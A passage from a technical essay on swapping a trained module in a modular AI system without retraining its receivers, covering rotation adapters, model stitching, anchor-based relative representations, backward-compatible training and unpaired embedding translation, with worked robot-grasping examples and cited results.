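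Information hiding can't prevent this by itself. Parnas noted that the two versions of the indexing program might be identical once they were running, so the hiding worked by limiting what programmers knew. A training procedure doesn't use the specification, and it adjusts the braking module to whatever numbers arrive, including their errors.

Developers can limit the damage by training each module on inputs calculated from the specification instead of on its current neighbour's output. The braking module would then learn from true distances, and a more accurate sensor could only help it. This requires a specification precise enough to calculate from, which exists for a distance or a reward error but not for most signals in the brain. Otherwise, developers have to retrain the modules that receive the changed signal, and $Z$ must include retraining as well as rewriting. If replacing the tail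 module means retraining the critic and the actor at 1.5 each, the option is again worth −0.1, even though their code hasn't changed.

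## Replacing a trained module without retraining the rest

Developers can sometimes avoid this retraining by translating the new module's output into the code the receivers already use. Translation is necessary because two modules trained for the same job usually send different lists of numbers for the same object.

### Why the codes differ

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, trained one small network several times from scratch on images of handwritten digits. The network compressed each image to two numbers and rebuilt the image from them, so each image became a point on a flat map. The distances between points were nearly the same in every run, but the coordinates differed, as if someone had turned or flipped the map. The half of the network that compresses and the half that rebuilds train together and can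 work with any orientation, so the one they end up with is random.

Suppose an object module sends two numbers, $(x, y)$, to a grasping module, which has learned to reach for a handle if $x - y$ is positive and for the rim if it is negative. After developers retrain the object module, the pair it sends for each object is the old pair rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise.

| Object | Old code | Score from old code | New code | Score from new code |
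|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | (3, 1) | 2 | (−1, 3) | −4 |
| Bowl | (1, 3) | −2 | (−3, 1) | −4 |
| Pan | (4, 2) | 2 | (−2, 4) | −6 |

After the object module is replaced, the robot reaches for the rim of every object, even a hot pan. The new module is as good as the old one, and a grasping module trained alongside it would work just as well, but the existing grasping module was trained on the old module's code. Checking the message format would not reveal the problem. Neither would a wiring map, which shows where the code goes but not which values stand for which parts of an object.

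### Turning the codes back

The simplest remedy is an adapter between the two modules. The developer runs the old and new object modules on the same objects, records the pairs of codes, and looks for the matrix $W$ that brings each new code $n_i$ closest to its old counterpart $o_i$:

$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert W n_i - o_i \rVert^2$$

If $W$ can only rotate or reflect, there is an exact solution, which Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, also uses. The developer adds up the products $o_i n_i^\top$ to get a matrix $M$, factors it by singular value decomposition as $U\Sigma V^\top$, and takes $W = UV^\top$. For the mug and the bowl,

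$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -6 & 10 \\ -10 & 6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the adapter turns $(x, y)$ into $(y, -x)$. The pan played no part in the fit, but its new code $(-2, 4)$ becomes $(4, 2)$, and the robot reaches for the handle again.

Joining parts of separately trained networks in this way is called model stitching. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced trainable joining layers in 2015, according to *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak keep the joining layer simple, usually linear, because they want to study the original representations and a powerful layer could perform the task itself. Developers also have a practical reason to keep the layer simple, since a large adapter is one more trained module to test.

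*Stitching for Neuroevolution* (2024) trains only the adapter, to reproduce the old module's output, as in the formula above. An earlier procedure trained each adapter on the final task instead, and tended to fail when the two codes had very different averages or spreads.

A linear adapter that can stretch and skew codes as well as rotate them has $d^2$ adjustable numbers, where $d$ is the code length. Each pair of codes supplies $d$ equations, so fitting the adapter to codes of 768 numbers, a common length, takes at least 768 pairs, and more if the match is noisy. A rotation has about half as many adjustable numbers and is often nearly as good. In *DuoJEPA* (2026), which translates between separately trained networks for different kinds of data, an unrestricted linear map was at most slightly better than a rotation at finding matching items. The paper's trained translator ended up close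 to a rotation, but not the best one, so it's worth comparing a trained adapter with the exact solution for the best rotation.

### Describing objects by their similarity to anchors

Moschella and colleagues avoid the adapter by changing what the modules send. The developer chooses some shared examples, called anchors, and each module represents an object by how similar the object's code is to each anchor's code. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two codes, which doesn't change when all of a module's codes rotate together.

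With the mug and the bowl as anchors, the old module describes the pan as

$$\left(\frac{4\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 1}{\sqrt{20}\sqrt{10}},\; \frac{4\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 3}{\sqrt{20}\sqrt{10}}\right) \approx (0.99,\ 0.71)$$

The new module's codes for the pan, mug and bowl are $(-2, 4)$, $(-1, 3)$ and $(-3, 1)$, which give the same two similarities. A grasping module that learned to compare these similarities would need no adapter. But it must have learned from them before the replacement, so developers have to adopt this method in advance, whereas they can add an adapter afterwards.

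In one test, Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier on one image network's codes and ran it on another's. With 20 categories, it scored 6 out of 100 on the raw codes and 81 with anchors, compared with 92 with anchors on its original network. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, it scored 0.1 on the raw codes and 45 with anchors, compared with 79 with anchors on its original network. Anchors made the swap possible, but the swap still lost much of the detail needed for the harder task.

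The original method also did badly with language models. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, gave the same sentences to pairs of small models and checked whether one model's description of each sentence was closest to the other's description of it. With random anchors and cosines, the descriptions matched in this way between 0.3% and 10% of the time. One reason is that transformers' codes tend to lie in a narrow cone, where all the angles are similar. Cosines also ignore length, so $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$ get the same description even if the length of a code indicates how confident the module is.

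Svendsen and colleagues replaced the cosine with

$$s(x, a) = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)$$

where $x$ is an object's code, $a$ is an anchor's, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all the module's codes. If a new module stretches, skews, rotates and shifts the old codes, $\Sigma$ changes in a way that exactly cancels the effect. They also made each anchor a learned average of many examples. Together the two changes raised the range to between 82% and 96%, although all the sentences came from templates. In a separate test on images, the new formula often did worse than cosines when the anchors were random.

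The improved method needs a lot of paired data. On images, results improved little beyond about 5,000 to 10,000 shared examples, which would also be enough to fit an ordinary adapter. The extra work makes most sense when developers expect to replace modules often, because they can avoid fitting an adapter to every new pair. Svendsen and colleagues give no guarantee for codes that differ by severe nonlinear distortion.

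### Training the new module to suit old receivers

Developers can also prevent the mismatch while they train the new module. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, worked on face search, where a system stores a code for every known photo and compares each new photo with the stored codes. A new network normally forces the operator to recompute all of them. To avoid this, they added a second term to the training objective:

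$$L = L(\text{new classifier}, \phi) + \lambda\, L(\text{old classifier}, \phi)$$

Here $\phi$ is the new network, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, and the old classifier stays frozen. The new network has to produce codes that both classifiers can use.

In the robot, the frozen grasping module would take the old classifier's place. A mug coded as $(-1, 3)$ would get the wrong grasp, so training would move the codes until the grasps were right. The mug's code wouldn't have to return to $(3, 1)$, since $(5, 2)$ would also lead the robot to the handle. This freedom seems to matter, because Shen and colleagues also tried pulling each new code directly towards the old one, and that failed almost completely.

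The old network was trained on photos of half the people in a collection of 1.7 million celebrity photos, and the new networks were trained on the whole collection. The table gives the share of searches that found the right person when the threshold allowed false matches in 1% of searches for people who weren't stored.

| Network for the new photos | Network for the stored photos | Right person found |
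|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0.0% |
| New, pulled towards the old codes | Old | 0.5% |
| New, backward-compatible (best version) | Old | 70.7% |
| New, backward-compatible (best version) | Same new network | 74.4% |
| New, trained independently | Same new network | 76.9% |

Compatibility lowered the best version's score by 2.5 points even after the operator had recomputed every code. *Darwinian Model Upgrades* (2022) later found the drop more serious, reporting significant losses when the new network handles both sides of the search.

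The method also failed outright in two of Shen and colleagues' tests. Adding a final step that removed negative numbers from the new codes cut the score to 17.7%. Changing the training objective in another test gave a score of 45.5%, compared with 54.2% for the old network. In a chain of three networks, each compatible with the one before, the third worked with codes from the first, but slightly less well than the second had. After many replacements, a system's newer modules may therefore become less compatible with its oldest receivers.

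A modular system usually has several receivers, which may need different things from the same code. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022) studies repeated updates in which the old receivers are never retrained. It describes a trade-off between the task the developers are improving and the other tasks that use the same code.

### Translating without matched examples

These methods all need either the old module's output for known inputs or a receiver trained on that output. If only a store of old codes remains, with no record of what they stood for, the developer has to match them to the new codes by the pattern they form. In the grasping example, the old codes for the mug and pan are 1.4 apart, those for the mug and bowl 2.8, and those for the bowl and pan 3.2. The new codes have the same three distances, and since all three differ, only one matching fits. With only the mug and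 the bowl, the developer could not tell which code was which.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used this idea on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent passages of text. Their program, vec2vec, translates each network's codes into a shared code and out again. It trains on four goals at once:

- a second network should be unable to tell translated codes from real ones;
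- a code that goes into the shared code and back should return unchanged;
- so should a code translated into the other network's code and back;
- translation should preserve the similarities between passages.

When they removed the third or fourth goal, the program no longer found the right matches.

On text like the training data, the right passage ranked first among 8,192 candidates between 82% and 100% of the time. On medical records the range was 1% to 100%, and only pairs of networks from the same family scored 100%. Training was also unreliable. For one pair of unrelated networks, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. Full training usually took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

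Dar got similar or better results with a much simpler method. It groups each network's codes into clusters, matches the clusters by their similarities to each other, fits a rotation and refines it. The right passage ranked first between 96% and 100% of the time, after less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. But Dar didn't repeat the medical test, so the simpler method may still have the earlier method's worst failure.

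Translation between pictures and text is still coarse. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) matched seven vision models to three language models without using matched image-text pairs. On average, 15.4% of the candidates were closer to the translated code than the correct one was, compared with 50% by chance and 0.06% for a model trained on 400 million matched pairs. Adding a few pairs helped a great deal. In one setting, their method given 20 pairs did as well as or better than five of seven other methods given 1,000.

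They also point out that nobody can yet tell reliably from unmatched codes alone whether a translation will work. A developer without pairs therefore can't check the result. Someone replacing a robot's module can usually run the old and new versions on the same inputs to get as many pairs as they need, so translation without pairs is a last resort.

### Whether different models converge

These methods work better if different networks arrange their representations in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when their designs and training data differ. Dar's rotations are good evidence of a shared arrangement among text models, and Schnaus and colleagues' results suggest that representations of pictures and text share a rougher one.

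The evidence that convergence increases with ability is weaker. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores partly by chance. After correcting for this, the researchers found that models still increasingly matched in which items they placed close together, but most of the evidence that their overall arrangements matched disappeared. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more similar than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on CKA, a common similarity measure). The untrained models had learned nothing, so part of the similarity must come from the models' shared design.

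Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed a real trend. It takes the best match among all pairs of layers, and the best-match score expected by chance varies between models. When they compared fixed layers instead, larger language models still tended to score higher, so they consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

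The distinction matters when replacing a module because a rotation can align the new module with the old one only if the distances between objects match. Suppose one module puts three objects at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another puts them at 0, 1 and 9. Each object has the same nearest neighbour in both, but no rotation turns one arrangement into the other. A receiver that reacts to values above 5 would react only to the second. A developer can measure how well two particular modules match without settling the general question.

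### Testing the replacement

Translated codes can have a high average similarity to the old codes and still be too inaccurate for the receiver to tell similar cases apart. In one of Jha and colleagues' translations of medical records, the average cosine similarity to the right code was 0.82, but the right record came first only 1% of the time and ranked about 1,414th on average. The translated codes were in roughly the right region, but so were thousands of other records. Tests should therefore include unfamiliar inputs and check whether the receiver can still distinguish similar cases.

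Average accuracy can also hide new mistakes. If the old system handled 90 of 100 objects correctly and the new one handles 92, it may have fixed seven errors and introduced five. Those five may be worse than the seven if the receivers had adapted to the old errors, as the braking module had. Developers can find the new errors by comparing the two systems case by case for every receiver. They should also check whether each receiver's confidence still matches its accuracy, especially after using cosines. The tests for leakage should be repeated with the adapter in place.

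The receiver's behaviour needs to be tested separately, even when the codes match well. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models could represent a problem in similar ways and still reason about it differently.

### When to retrain everything

Shen and colleagues measure what a compatible replacement achieves as a share of the full improvement:

$$G = \frac{M_{\text{mixed}} - M_{\text{old}}}{M_{\text{full}} - M_{\text{old}}}$$

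$M_{\text{old}}$ is the old system's score, $M_{\text{mixed}}$ is the score with the new network and old stored codes, and $M_{\text{full}}$ is the score after a full update. The best version gives $(70.7 - 59.3)/(76.9 - 59.3)$, or about 65% of the gain from a full update. Losing the other 35% may be acceptable to avoid recomputing the codes for billions of photos, but for a personal collection, recomputing them is only a minor inconvenience.

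The same comparison applies to modules. If an adapter costs 1 unit to fit and its lower accuracy costs 0.5 units a month, retraining the receivers for 4 units becomes cheaper after six months. Retraining makes more sense when the receivers are few and small and their training data is still available. An adapter is more attractive when many receivers share one code or when outside companies built them. Repeated replacements also favour retraining if each one adds another adapter to a chain, because errors can build up. To avoid a chain, developers can keep some old codes and the inputs that produced them, and fit each new adapter directly to those.

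If the speculative account of how the cortex joined the older brain is right, brains avoid the problem because their receivers keep learning. Developers could let receivers keep learning too, but they would then have to retest the receivers as well as the new module.

### Signals that the old code never carried

An adapter can't add information to the codes it translates. Suppose the old object module sends $(3, 1)$ for every mug, full or empty. An adapter always gives the same output for the same input, so its output can't indicate to the grasping module which mugs might spill. If the new object module sends different codes for full and empty mugs, an adapter that reproduces the old codes removes the difference. To benefit from the difference, the grasping module has to receive it and learn to use it.

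Changing the tail module from a reward error to an action prediction error creates the same problem. No adapter can calculate the action error from the reward error, because the reward error is 0 whenever the reward is as expected, whether the robot did what it usually does or something unusual.

Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, prepare for some such changes by storing extra information with each code in case a later network can use it. When a new network arrives, a learned translator combines the old code and the extra information into a code in the new form. On ImageNet this improved retrieval accuracy by 18.1% over backward-compatible training, and the new network could train without any compatibility requirement. However, the extra information has to come from the original input, so a design that stored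 additional details of every reward would still have no record of how habitual the robot's actions were.
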